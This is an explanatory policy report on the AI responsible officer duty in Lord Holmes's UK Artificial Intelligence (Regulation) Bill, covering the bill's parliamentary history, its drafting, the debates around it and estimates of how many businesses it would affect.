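# The AI responsible officer duty in Lord Holmes's UK Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill

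## What is Lord Holmes's bill, and what happened to it?

Clause 4 of the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have obliged ministers to require every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI officer responsible for the safe, ethical and unbiased use of AI in that business. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the bill in the House of Lords in November 2023 and again in March 2025, and neither version became law.

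Lord Holmes, a Conservative life peer, was not a minister when he introduced the bill, so it is a private member's bill. Few of these become law without government support, because the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons. Bills that ministers dislike or don't care about tend to run out of time.

If the bill had become law, a minister would still have had to make regulations under clause 4 before any business was obliged to appoint an AI officer. Regulations are detailed rules that a minister makes under powers in an Act. Members can amend a bill's wording during its several stages in both Houses, but Parliament usually accepts or rejects regulations whole, after a short debate or none.

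The bill has nine clauses. Clause 1 would create an AI Authority, a new public body. *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Lord Holmes's summary dated February 2026, says the Authority would coordinate existing regulators, identify gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. Clause 2 sets out principles for regulating AI. Clause 3 provides for sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, and clause 4 for the AI officer. Clause 5 covers transparency, intellectual property and labelling, and clause 6 covers public engagement. The last three clauses define terms, govern the making of regulations and set out where and when the Act would apply. Lord Holmes left the AI officer out of his summary, so he probably did not see clause 4 as the bill's main selling point.

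### The passage of the two bills

Lord Holmes introduced the first version of the bill on 22 November 2023. Peers debated its general principles at second reading on 22 March 2024. On 24 April the Lords skipped committee stage, where members normally go through the text line by line. The bill passed third reading on 10 May and was ready for the Commons. Twelve days later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election, and the bill fell when Parliament dissolved.

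Passing the Lords was a limited endorsement, because peers rarely vote down a private member's bill and never tested this one's drafting in committee. At the end of May 2024, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), the official page for the bill, still listed the text of 22 November 2023 as current, so Clause 4 had passed the Lords unchanged.

Lord Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025, but this time it never got a second reading. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, the official record of proceedings, has only a few lines on the first reading, because that stage is a formality with no debate. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage. A separate UK Parliament record of the bill's papers contains only the text as introduced, and classes the bill as neither withdrawn nor defeated.

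The bill then lapsed because the 2024–26 session of Parliament ended in spring 2026, and a private member's bill cannot carry over from one session to the next. Some government bills can carry over. For example, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, discussed later in this report, began in November 2025 and resumed in the new session on 14 May 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

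There is no sign of a third version of Lord Holmes's bill in the 2026–27 session. Peers who want an early slot for a private member's bill enter a random ballot. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords in June 2026 that he had proposed a bill to put the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, on a statutory footing. His bill was not drawn in the ballot.

### Government policy, 2023 to 2026

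When Lord Holmes first introduced his bill, the Conservative government already had a policy on AI that did not involve an Act. Its White Paper of March 2023 set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the means to contest a decision. It left existing regulators to apply them, at first without any new legal duty to do so. By his own summary, the principles Lord Holmes wanted in statute are those five plus inclusion. He also proposed to give them legal force, create the AI Authority and place a set of duties on businesses, including a duty to have an AI officer.

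Labour came to power in July 2024 with a different promise. In the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out the government's programme for the session, ministers promised to seek legislation that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful" AI models, as quoted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026). This was narrower than clause 4. It would have covered the companies that build the most capable models, but not an employer that buys software to sift job applications, which is the sort of case Lord Holmes repeatedly raises.

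No such bill appeared, and the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. The government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses across the economy test new products in sandboxes. Clause 3 of Lord Holmes's bill therefore has a rough counterpart in government policy, but Clause 4 does not.

Instead of an AI Act, ministers rely on regulation at the point of use, which leaves most AI to the existing regulator of the sector where it is used. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicines, and the legal regulators deal with AI in law firms. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe AI-powered innovation. A business therefore answers to its own regulator under rules that mostly predate AI, and those rules determine whether it must name someone as responsible for AI.

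### The debate of 4 June 2026

Lord Holmes secured an hour's debate in Grand Committee on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). He criticised the government's approach as "wait and see" and listed people he said it had failed, including young job applicants rejected by AI systems without knowing that AI was involved. He asked for statutory principles, labelling to protect creative work, and public engagement. His only sentence on the AI officer was "We need to look to AI responsible officers across business."

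No other speaker took up the AI responsible officer duty. The sixteen members who spoke between Lord Holmes and the minister argued about other things. Several wanted rules to apply when companies develop AI, before anyone uses it. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, favoured a unified set of principles and preferably a single regulator. Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, opposed a single regulator but supported a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. Baroness Harding wanted a commission modelled on the Warnock committee, which examined the ethics of embryo research in the 1980s. Lord Young of Acton opposed a cross-sector regulator and feared that more red tape would favour large firms with compliance departments over small ones without.

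There was a fair amount of support from all sides of the House for some kind of AI legislation, but that support did not necessarily extend to clause 4. A peer can want a statutory testing institute or binding rules for frontier developers without having a view on whether a dental practice should have an AI officer.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not mention AI officers either, though an earlier minister had objected directly to the idea in 2024. She argued more generally for regulating AI at the point of use, because it is a general-purpose technology with many applications and sector regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own markets. Some existing laws, such as data protection law and the Online Safety Act, already apply to AI, sometimes across sectors. When Lord Harper pressed her on why the government had moved away from its original commitment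 to legislate, she gave much the same answer.

Lord Holmes then asked Baroness Lloyd what happens in a field that has no competent regulator, and how a citizen who meets AI in health, tax, education and benefits can expect consistent treatment. She answered only the second question, saying that all regulation balances consistency against context and that consistency is not always the most important consideration. The first question is more awkward for the government, because regulating AI at the point of use requires a regulator there. A duty to appoint an AI officer would at least apply to businesses in fields without a regulator, although somebody would still have to enforce it.

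### From July to December 2026

The exchange resumed in the Lords on 16 July, when, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister told peers that "we will legislate where we need to" and that regulation specific to each context remained the best approach. Lord Holmes asked whether a sector-by-sector policy would produce "accountability deficits" that an AI bill could resolve. She answered that the government would always look for gaps in the law and act if necessary. Her statements allow for legislation but do not commit ministers to any, let alone to requiring an AI officer.

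Andy Burnham became prime minister that month, and his government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported pressure on the new government to clarify its AI funding and strategy. AI had moved up the government's list of priorities, but it stayed with the same minister. Kanishka Narayan, already a junior minister responsible for AI, became Minister of State for AI on 20 July, with the right to attend Cabinet.

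The most substantial call for an AI Act came on 14 September from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee concluded that existing law was "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It wanted bans on the most dangerous uses, prior approval for high-risk systems, and due diligence duties on every organisation in the supply chain, with heavier duties where the risk is greater.

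Much of this resembles Lord Holmes's programme, though the committee's regulator would be a good deal stronger than his AI Authority. The Joint Committee on Human Rights set out its proposals under headings including prohibitions, prior approval, due diligence, transparency, automated decisions and the regulator, but none of them is about a named officer. The committee complained that large developers can pass liability down to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. It thought responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Clause 4 would require an AI officer at developers and at even the smallest deployers, and it is not obvious that the committee would have thought this worthwhile for the smallest deployers.

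The government had two months to reply, which ran out in mid-November. It does not appear to have published a response by early December.

In the meantime, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It listed ten gaps, including weak protection for whistleblowers and missing powers to examine models before release, make companies report incidents and halt a deployment. The list does not include the absence of a named responsible person. The committee did suggest a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, but that duty would fall on the company.

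In 2026 the government came closest to legislating on AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services and their suppliers from cyber attack. On 12 October it announced that it would explore using the bill to deal with emerging AI risks, including loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so much of the substance would again come in regulations.

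Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as a broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world. On her account, the government could inspect them, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith, a critic of the clause, objected that Parliament would have very little time to examine it. Even on her reading, the power concerns models used in essential services and their developers, whereas clause 4 would have covered a shop or a recruitment agency that uses AI.

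The cyber bill was still going through Parliament at the start of December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

The government had by then decided to wait for other countries before pursuing a general AI Act. Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that nations must agree on the core principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Britain would seek common standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and would prioritise this over dedicated legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

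Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a blunter reason on 7 December, when he told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). This worry makes most sense for rules on the foreign companies that build those models. It is a much weaker objection to requiring British firms that use them to put somebody in charge of that use.

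## What would the AI officer have had to do?

Clause 4 would have required the AI officer to ensure that the business used AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way. The officer would also have had to keep bias out of the data the business used in AI, as far as reasonably practicable. The clause is about fifteen lines long and leaves most details of the job to regulations, which ministers never made.

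The wording discussed here was published by UK Parliament in November 2023. When Lord Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025, he seems to have changed only the year in the Act's title. Whittaker wrote in *AI Regulations for the UK*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the second bill "remains the same" as the first, and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* (2025) describes the same two duties.

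### The minister's part

Clause 4(1) obliges the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, to make the regulations, but only after consulting the AI Authority, which would not have existed when the Act passed. To create it, the minister would have had to make separate regulations and get both Houses to approve them. Clause 4 sets no deadline for any of this, so a government that disliked the idea of AI officers could have taken years, although a court might eventually have ordered the minister to act.

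The regulations on AI officers would be easier to get through Parliament than those creating the Authority. Under clause 8, they would stand unless either House voted to annul them, which rarely happens. Both Houses would have to approve them in advance only if they created an offence or imposed a fee, penalty or fine.

Clause 4(3) also lets the minister amend the officer's duties later, again by regulations, after consulting whoever they think appropriate. A minister who found "ensure" too strong could replace it with "advise on" without a new Act and probably without a vote in Parliament.

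### Which businesses would need an AI officer?

The duty would apply to "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI", regardless of its number of staff, turnover or level of risk. The word "uses" matters most, because many more businesses use AI than build it. The law firm Clyde & Co's summary, *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025), mentions only businesses that develop or deploy AI, which makes the duty look much narrower than it is.

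Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to "perceive environments through the use of data", interpret data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of a specific objective. Because the definition covers programming as well as training, it could include software that follows hand-written rules if that software imitates some mental ability.

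Nicole Simpson, in a Burges Salmon note written when the bill first appeared, compared this definition with two other approaches. The government's 2023 White Paper deliberately left AI undefined and treated autonomy and adaptability as the reasons it might need special rules. Clause 7 mentions neither. The definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and also mentions autonomy and adaptiveness. An old scoring program that applies a fixed formula infers very little, but it might still count as AI under clause 7.

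The definition may be too narrow in one respect. The three abilities are joined by "and", so a system needs all of them, and it is a bit of a stretch to say that a program for ranking CVs perceives an environment, as a robot or a self-driving car does. A court would probably read the phrase broadly, since otherwise the bill would miss much of what Lord Holmes wanted to regulate. Clause 7(2) removes the doubt for generative AI by expressly including large language models, so a café whose owner asks a chatbot to write the menu would be using AI and would need an AI officer.

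The minister might not have been able to exempt the café, because clause 4 doesn't provide for exemptions. It also lacks the wording in clause 5, on transparency and intellectual property, that allows regulations to "make different provision for different cases". A minister who left small firms out would have risked a legal challenge on the ground that "any business" includes them. It might have been safer to use clause 4(3) to give small firms lighter duties, though it is not certain that the power allows this.

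### The two duties

Under the duty on use, the officer must "ensure" that the business's use of AI is "safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory". The duty is unqualified, so an officer who took every sensible precaution would still have failed if the business's AI turned out to be unsafe or biased.

The bill does not define any of the four adjectives. "Non-discriminatory" is the easiest to interpret, because the Equality Act 2010 already defines unlawful discrimination. "Unbiased" presumably means something more, or the drafter would not have needed both words. "Ethical" has no settled legal meaning, and two conscientious officers could easily disagree about whether it is ethical to use AI to monitor how fast warehouse staff work.

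The duty on data is weaker, since the officer must keep bias out of the data that the business uses in AI only "so far as reasonably practicable". In health and safety law, that phrase means people need not remove a risk if the cost and trouble of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Clause 4 also refers to clause 2(1)(c)(iii), the principle that AI should not discriminate unlawfully or, so far as reasonably practicable, perpetuate unlawful discrimination already present in its input data. The cross-reference suggests that "unbiased" data means data that will not perpetuate unlawful discrimination, which is a narrower and more workable test than freedom from every statistical skew.

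Qualifying the duty on data makes sense, because records of past human decisions nearly always contain some bias. But the qualification would have given an AI officer little protection. If biased data led to biased decisions, the officer would have broken the duty on use, even if they could show that cleaning the data any further was impracticable.

In 2025, Lord Holmes proposed a narrower AI officer duty as an amendment to a government bill. His text, amendment 290 in UK Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill*, covers only AI that a business uses in relation to its workers, and it drops the consultation with the AI Authority, which that bill would not have created. He kept the unqualified duty on use and the qualified duty on data almost word for word.

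### Publishing the officer's name

Clause 4(2) is the only part of the clause that would work without regulations. It amends section 414C(7)(b) of the Companies Act 2006, which lists subjects for the strategic report, a yearly narrative report that many UK companies must publish. The list covers the environment, employees, and social, community and human rights issues. The bill would add "any development, deployment or use of AI by the company", along with the AI officer's name and activities. Because the whole Act would come into force on the day it passed, the list would mention the AI officer before any company had to appoint one.

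Most businesses would not have had to publish their AI officer's name. *Companies Act 2006, Section 414C* (2006) applies this list only to quoted companies. Section 385, in *Part 15 Accounts and reports*, defines these as companies whose shares are on the UK's official list, officially listed in a European Economic Area state, or traded on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Most small companies don't have to produce a strategic report, according to the Financial Reporting Council's guide, *Companies Act 2006 Disclosure Requirements for the Strategic Report, Directors’ Report* (2025). A large private manufacturer, a firm of solicitors and a corner shop would all have needed an AI officer if they used AI, but none would have had to name that person publicly.

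Quoted companies would also have had a lot of discretion over what to report. They must cover the listed subjects only as far as is necessary to understand the business's development, performance and position. A supermarket could fairly argue that shareholders can understand its business without knowing who its AI officer is. A company that leaves out the environment, its employees or social issues must say so in the report. But that rule refers to the three existing paragraphs by number, and the bill does not extend it to the new one, so a company could have left out AI without saying so.

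On the bill's wording, a big listed company could have complied with the law without mentioning its AI officer anywhere. Banks, insurers and companies traded on a UK regulated market generally have to publish a separate non-financial and sustainability information statement if they have more than 500 employees. Under section 414CB, *Contents of non-financial and sustainability information statement*, a company whose statement is complete also counts as having met section 414C(7), except on community issues. The required contents include climate, employees, human rights and bribery but not AI, and the bill would not have added it. The bill's new line in section 414C(7) would therefore have mattered mainly to quoted companies with 500 employees or fewer.

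Lord Holmes can hardly have intended that. *Amendment 111ZA*, his speech to the Lords in July 2025, described the same insertion in his employment amendment as mirroring other reporting obligations under the Companies Act. It does mirror them, so it would have inherited all their exceptions. A free-standing rule requiring every business to publish its AI officer's name would have been simpler and far more useful to someone with a complaint.

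The list may soon be abolished anyway. In September 2026 the government opened a consultation on cutting back company reports, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026), which closed on 30 November. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, *Government consultation on modernising corporate reporting*, ministers propose to remove the compulsory disclosures on the environment, employees, and social, community and human rights matters. Quoted companies would report on these only where they were financially material to investors and creditors. In *Modernising corporate reporting*, Slaughter and May expects the outcome by the end of May 2027 and no change in the law before that summer. If the proposal goes through, a third version of Lord Holmes's bill would need to put the disclosure somewhere else.

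### Enforcement and proportionality

Clause 4 contains no penalty, but clause 8(2) allows regulations under the Act to create offences and to require payment of fees, penalties and fines, with no upper limit. The minister would therefore have decided whether to punish anyone, and whom. The regulations could have made it an offence for a business to have no AI officer. They could also have made it an offence for the officer to breach the duty on use, which would be harsh because that duty is absolute.

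The bill gives nobody the job of checking on AI officers. The AI Authority's functions do not include inspecting or fining businesses. The closest thing to a check is clause 5, under which the minister's regulations would require businesses to let independent auditors accredited by the Authority examine their processes and systems. An auditor could presumably ask to meet the AI officer.

A small business worried about these duties might have turned to the proportionality principle in clause 2(1)(d). Under that principle, a burden in respect of AI should be proportionate to its benefits, taking account of the product or service, the risk to consumers and others, the cost of compliance and the effect on the UK's international competitiveness. Requiring a café to have an AI officer would probably be disproportionate.

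The principles in clause 2 are ones that "the AI Authority must have regard to", but they don't bind the minister, who would have written the rules on AI officers. If consulted, the Authority could have advised that the rules were too heavy for small firms, but the minister could have gone ahead anyway. The minister could also have amended the principles by regulations, with the approval of both Houses. Lord Holmes has assured the Lords that the role would be proportionate, but a business that disagreed would have had to persuade a court that the regulations were unlawful on ordinary grounds such as irrationality, which is hard to do.

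The principles in clause 2 would have affected businesses only indirectly, through how the Authority and existing regulators used them. Clyde & Co told clients that businesses would have to adhere to the clause's five main principles, but the text doesn't support that reading.

### What the regulations would have had to settle

Clause 4 has no rule on seniority or qualifications, so a business could have designated its chief executive or a trainee. Lord Holmes may have had someone senior in mind. *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025) cites a Better Hiring Institute recommendation that organisations should have a "Chief AI Officer" and calls it consistent with the bill. The clause also leaves unclear whether several small firms could share one officer or hire one from outside.

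The officer would also have had no stated powers. Ensuring that AI is safe requires being able to see how it works and to switch it off, but clause 4 provides for neither. It also does not guarantee the officer's independence or protect them from dismissal for giving unwelcome advice, whereas data protection law does both for data protection officers. The duties belong to the officer personally, but the clause does not specify whether the officer could be sued or fined for failing to carry them out. In finance, the Senior Managers Regime addresses that question for named executives.

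The bill never defines "business", so it is unclear which organisations count as one. A council or a hospital probably would not. Clause 5 applies its rules on training data to "any person", but the drafter did not use that wider term in clause 4. The eight case studies in Lord Holmes's 2025 report also suggest that clause 4 does not cover public bodies. For a benefit claimant harmed by a faulty government algorithm, he proposed the principles in clause 2 and mentioned a separate bill on public authorities. He listed clause 4 as a remedy in only one case, the job seeker's. Yet in his July 2025 speech he wanted AI officers in "all organisations" that develop, deploy and use AI.

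It is also unclear whether a foreign firm, such as a California developer with British customers but no British office, would need an AI officer. Clause 9 extends the Act to the whole of the UK, but that only establishes where it would be law.

### A recruitment agency and a bank

Suppose a recruitment agency with 12 staff buys a tool that ranks CVs. Under all but the narrowest reading of clause 7, the agency uses AI and so needs an AI officer. The obvious choice is the owner, who can cancel the contract if something goes wrong.

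Suppose the tool has the same fault as a recruitment system that Amazon dropped in 2018. Lord Holmes's report recounts that Amazon's system marked down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities, because its training data came from years in which the company had mostly hired men. The CVs and job descriptions that the agency feeds into its tool may be fair. The owner can ask the supplier for test results, compare how men and women fare, and have someone read a sample of the rejected CVs. But with a few dozen applicants for each job, all of these checks could easily miss a modest bias. The owner would then have broken the duty on use despite having met the duty on data.

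The supplier would also need an AI officer, because it develops AI. But the duty on use covers only the use of AI "by the business", and here the agency uses the tool, unless running it online for customers counts as the supplier's own use. The duty on data plainly applies to the supplier, since it chose the training data, but that duty requires only what is reasonably practicable. It seems the wrong way round that the agency's owner, who cannot inspect the model, has an absolute duty, while the supplier, which could retrain it, might have only the qualified one.

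A listed bank that builds and uses its own credit model would avoid this split, because one AI officer would be responsible for both the training data and the lending decisions. The bank has statisticians, so it could reasonably do much more than the agency to find traces of past discrimination in its loan records. It would still have trouble with "unbiased", because a model's scores can be equally reliable for two groups while the bank turns away more creditworthy applicants from one of them. The AI officer would have to decide which kind of fairness the law required, because the bill doesn't specify one.

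Neither business would be likely to publish the officer's name. The agency is not a quoted company. The bank is, but if it has more than 500 employees it could rely on its non-financial statement. A smaller listed bank could argue that investors need to know about the credit model but not the officer. Financial regulators already supervise the bank, but recruitment had no competent regulator for AI, as Holmes told the Lords. Unless the regulations had given someone the task, nobody would have checked whether the agency had an AI officer.

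## What were the arguments for and against the officer?

Lord Holmes defended clause 4 mainly by saying that a business would not have to hire anyone. According to Hansard, he asked peers at second reading on 22 March 2024 to think of the AI officer "not as a person but as a role". He said a start-up would not need "a whole person" for the role, but somebody had to perform it. He added that any business would understand the reporting requirements and that the proportionality principle would apply.

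He was right that nothing in clause 4 stops an AI officer from having another job. The owner of a recruitment agency could add the title to her existing ones. His other two assurances are weaker, since most businesses never write a strategic report and the proportionality principle would not have bound the minister. His main argument, that the officer is a role, addresses the hours but not the responsibility, because a part-time officer would have had the same unqualified duty to ensure safe and unbiased use of AI as a full-time one.

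### The case for an AI officer

Lord Holmes wanted the role because AI already affects people without their knowing it. His examples were a job applicant left off a shortlist, a borrower refused a loan, and a patient waiting for a liver transplant. An AI officer in the business would have had a duty to look for errors that the applicant or borrower could not spot.

Lord Kirkhope, a Conservative who had worked on EU data protection law in Brussels, argued more generally that every algorithm released into the world must have "a clearly identifiable human or corporate entity behind ...". A company is already such an entity, and a rejected applicant can already sue it for discrimination. Clause 4 therefore adds something only if a company takes more care when one of its own people has to answer for AI. That is plausible, but nobody in the debate offered evidence for it. The best place to look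 for evidence is in the officer duties that already exist.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's safety online, called herself a fan of the bill and said she had raised AI officers several times in the House. The chief executive of the International Association of Privacy Professionals had told her that the world needs hundreds of thousands of AI professionals, who would need standards and norms to work within, and that the UK was well placed to produce them. On this view a legal duty would create demand for trained people. Their profession could then work out what clause 4 leaves vague, such as how much testing for bias is enough.

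The association trains and certifies privacy specialists, so it stood to gain from the idea. That doesn't make it wrong, and auditors developed shared standards partly because the law required companies to use auditors. But Baroness Kidron's argument conflicts with Lord Holmes's, because a professional costs money and takes time to train, while a founder who does the job in a spare hour is unlikely to meet any professional standard. Clause 4 sets no qualifications, so it would have allowed Lord Holmes's version of the officer and done little to bring about Baroness Kidron's.

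### Too soon, and too burdensome

Viscount Camrose, the minister who replied, was the only speaker to object to AI officers. The bill's other critics that day concentrated on the AI Authority. Camrose accepted that developers of the most capable systems might eventually need binding rules, including rules on accountability. But he thought it was "too soon to mandate measures such as AI-responsible officers", even for those systems, because the government first needed to understand more about the risks and which remedies worked. He also warned that the duty could soon impose a burden out of proportion to the risk in "most uses of AI".

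Lord Holmes had already asked what anyone would know in 12 months that they did not know then. The objection about timing would be strong against a rule that prescribed a particular test or technology, because such rules date quickly, but it is weaker against a rule that somebody must be in charge, which a business could follow however the technology changed. Not knowing the risks is arguably a reason to have someone watching for them. Viscount Camrose had a better point about the duty on use, because it seems unfair to make a person ensure that AI is safe before anyone knows what that takes.

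The argument for waiting has also weakened over time. In the same debate, Labour's front bench said that a Labour government "would act decisively and not delay", though it stayed open-minded about Lord Holmes's particular solution. In office, Labour kept to regulation at the point of use, and its ministers do not appear to have explained what they would need to learn before deciding on AI officers. Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in September 2026 that "at present we are unprepared" for the consequences of AI. But he also wanted regulation to be proportionate and to target the greatest risks, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). He disagreed with Viscount Camrose much more about timing than about proportionality.

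### How many businesses would need an AI officer?

Neither side put a number on the burden in 2024, but a rough estimate is easy to make. The UK has 5.6 million businesses, according to the latest official estimate, reported in *UK business population falls by 104,000 as self-employed numbers drop* (Ingham, 2026). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. The 28% figure is the better one for the whole country because the great majority of UK businesses are tiny.

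5.6 million × 28% = about 1.6 million AI officers

The 1.6 million officers would outnumber the "hundreds of thousands" of AI professionals that Baroness Kidron's visitor thought the whole world needed, so nearly all the officers would have to be amateurs, at least at first.

The number of AI officers depends heavily on what counts as a business. *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline* (Ingham, 2026) reports a lender's analysis of ONS data that found only 2.89 million active businesses. Applying the same 28% to that count gives about 800,000 officers. The lower count leaves out many sole traders who are not registered for VAT or payroll tax. The ONS also draws its AI survey from registered businesses, so applying 28% to all 5.6 million assumes that unregistered sole traders use AI about as much as registered businesses do.

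The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) suggests the opposite. It found that 86% of businesses handled digitised data, and 41% of those used AI for at least one purpose. This implies that about 35% of all businesses use AI, which would mean roughly 2 million AI officers on the larger count.

The number of officers the bill would require has also grown fast. In late December 2025, 25% of businesses of all sizes used AI, up 15 percentage points since September 2023, according to ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). So about one business in ten used AI when Lord Holmes first introduced the bill, which implies around 560,000 AI officers on today's count of businesses. By the middle of 2026, the same wording would have required nearly three times as many.

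All these estimates probably miss much informal use. ONS found that 55% of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. Some of the gap comes from people using AI to study, but some must come from staff who use a chatbot at work without telling anyone. Clause 4 does not make clear whether a business "uses" AI when an employee does this. If so, a business could need an AI officer without its owner knowing that it uses AI.

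The ONS survey also leaves out several industries, including farming, energy, and finance and insurance. It covers a list of specific technologies, whereas the bill's definition might include older rule-based software. The survey is voluntary, and 38,637 businesses replied in June, a response rate of 26.7%. The estimate of 1.6 million is good enough to show the scale of the duty, but not to calculate its cost.

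Lord Holmes's defence has some force because being an AI officer need not be a full-time job. If each of the 1.6 million officers spent an hour a month on the role, the total would be about 19 million hours a year, or roughly 12,000 full-time jobs, which is a modest burden for an economy the size of the UK's. At a day a month, it would be closer to 85,000 full-time jobs. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, because ministers never wrote the regulations that would have set out what an AI officer had to do each month.

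Viscount Camrose's point about "most uses" fits the data. Among the smallest businesses that use AI, only 17% told ONS they use it extensively. If that held across the 1.6 million, about 270,000 would be extensive users and the other 1.3 million would need an AI officer for fairly light use. But how much a business uses AI is a poor guide to risk. A landlord who uses one AI tool twice a year to choose tenants could do more harm than a design studio that uses image generators all day. An exemption based on what the AI is used to decide would make more sense than one based on how much a business uses it or how many people work there.

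### Can one person answer for AI?

The law firm Ropes & Gray raised a different problem in a note to clients a few days after Lord Holmes introduced the first bill. The firm said that responsibility for AI "shouldn't be one individual". It said a business needs people from at least its compliance, technology, product, HR and legal teams, and that the legal team needs specialists in privacy, intellectual property, competition and commercial law.

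This is good advice for a large company. A lawyer may not know whether a model's error rates are acceptable, and an engineer may not know when a difference between men and women amounts to unlawful discrimination. But clause 4 would not have stopped a company from forming such a team. Companies put one finance director in charge of whole departments of accountants, and an AI officer could likewise chair the group, collect its advice and make sure somebody had done each check.

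The objection is stronger against the duty on use. An officer who relies on five departments can make sure that they meet and record their conclusions, but she cannot guarantee that all five are right. Clause 4 would still have made her responsible for the result. A duty to take reasonable steps, or to maintain a system for checking AI, would be much better suited to someone who coordinates other people's work.

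A small business, by contrast, may have no departments to coordinate. The owner of the recruitment agency would handle compliance, HR and the AI officer's duties herself. She would have to buy in expertise or trust her supplier, and clause 4 gave her no right to require the supplier to give her any information.

Ropes & Gray expected the bill to fail but thought that this "almost doesn't matter", because employers across Britain were already asking somebody to take responsibility for AI. If large companies are appointing such people anyway, supporters can argue that a legal duty would add little work for them, while opponents can reply that it would therefore achieve little. The duty would make the most difference in businesses that had not considered who should be responsible for AI, and many of those are small firms for which the burden is hardest to justify.

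### The risk of a scapegoat

An AI officer could also be blamed for someone else's decisions. Suppose a sales director at a retailer insists on launching a pricing tool before the AI officer has finished testing it. If the tool discriminates, clause 4 makes the officer responsible, but it gives her no power to delay the launch. A cynical board might appoint a junior employee because he would be cheap and easy to dismiss.

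This risk arises mainly in companies large enough that one person answers for AI while others choose it. It is lowest in the smallest businesses, where an owner who is also the AI officer can cancel any tool and has no subordinate to blame.

Requiring the AI officer to be senior or qualified would help. Licensed nuclear sites in Britain, for example, must use suitably qualified and experienced people for work that could affect safety. But a qualification that made sense for a bank would be too expensive for a furniture workshop, so the requirements would have to get stricter with the size of the business or the risk from its AI. Seniority also creates a problem, because an executive with the power to stop a project may well be the one who approved it. The simplest fix would be to give the officer the right to see the systems, the right to report to the board and protection from dismissal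 for doing so, while leaving the company liable for any harm.

### The Employment Rights Bill

In 2025, Lord Holmes tried to add his narrower version of the AI officer duty to the government's Employment Rights Bill through amendment 290. He was the only sponsor named for it in UK Parliament's *Corrected Ninth Marshalled List of Amendments*. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, co-sponsored two of his other AI amendments but not this one.

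Limiting the duty to workers partly answered the objection about burden. A sole trader with no staff would have been exempt, as would a café that used AI only for its menus. The amendment also contained no penalty and no power to create one. But the narrower wording may have excluded the case Lord Holmes cared about most, because someone turned down for a job is not usually one of the business's workers. His amendment didn't define "worker". A government amendment in the same list defined it to include people seeking work, but only for the part of the bill on enforcement.

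In committee on 5 June 2025, Lord Holmes again told peers not to think of the role as burdensome. According to Westminster Brief, which carries parliamentary debates, he said that "because of the proportionality principle" it simply meant employers would have to report on their use of AI. This was a poor description of his own text. Neither amendment 290 nor the list of AI principles in amendment 289, which he had tabled alongside it, mentioned proportionality. The officer's duties, carried over from clause 4, also went well beyond reporting.

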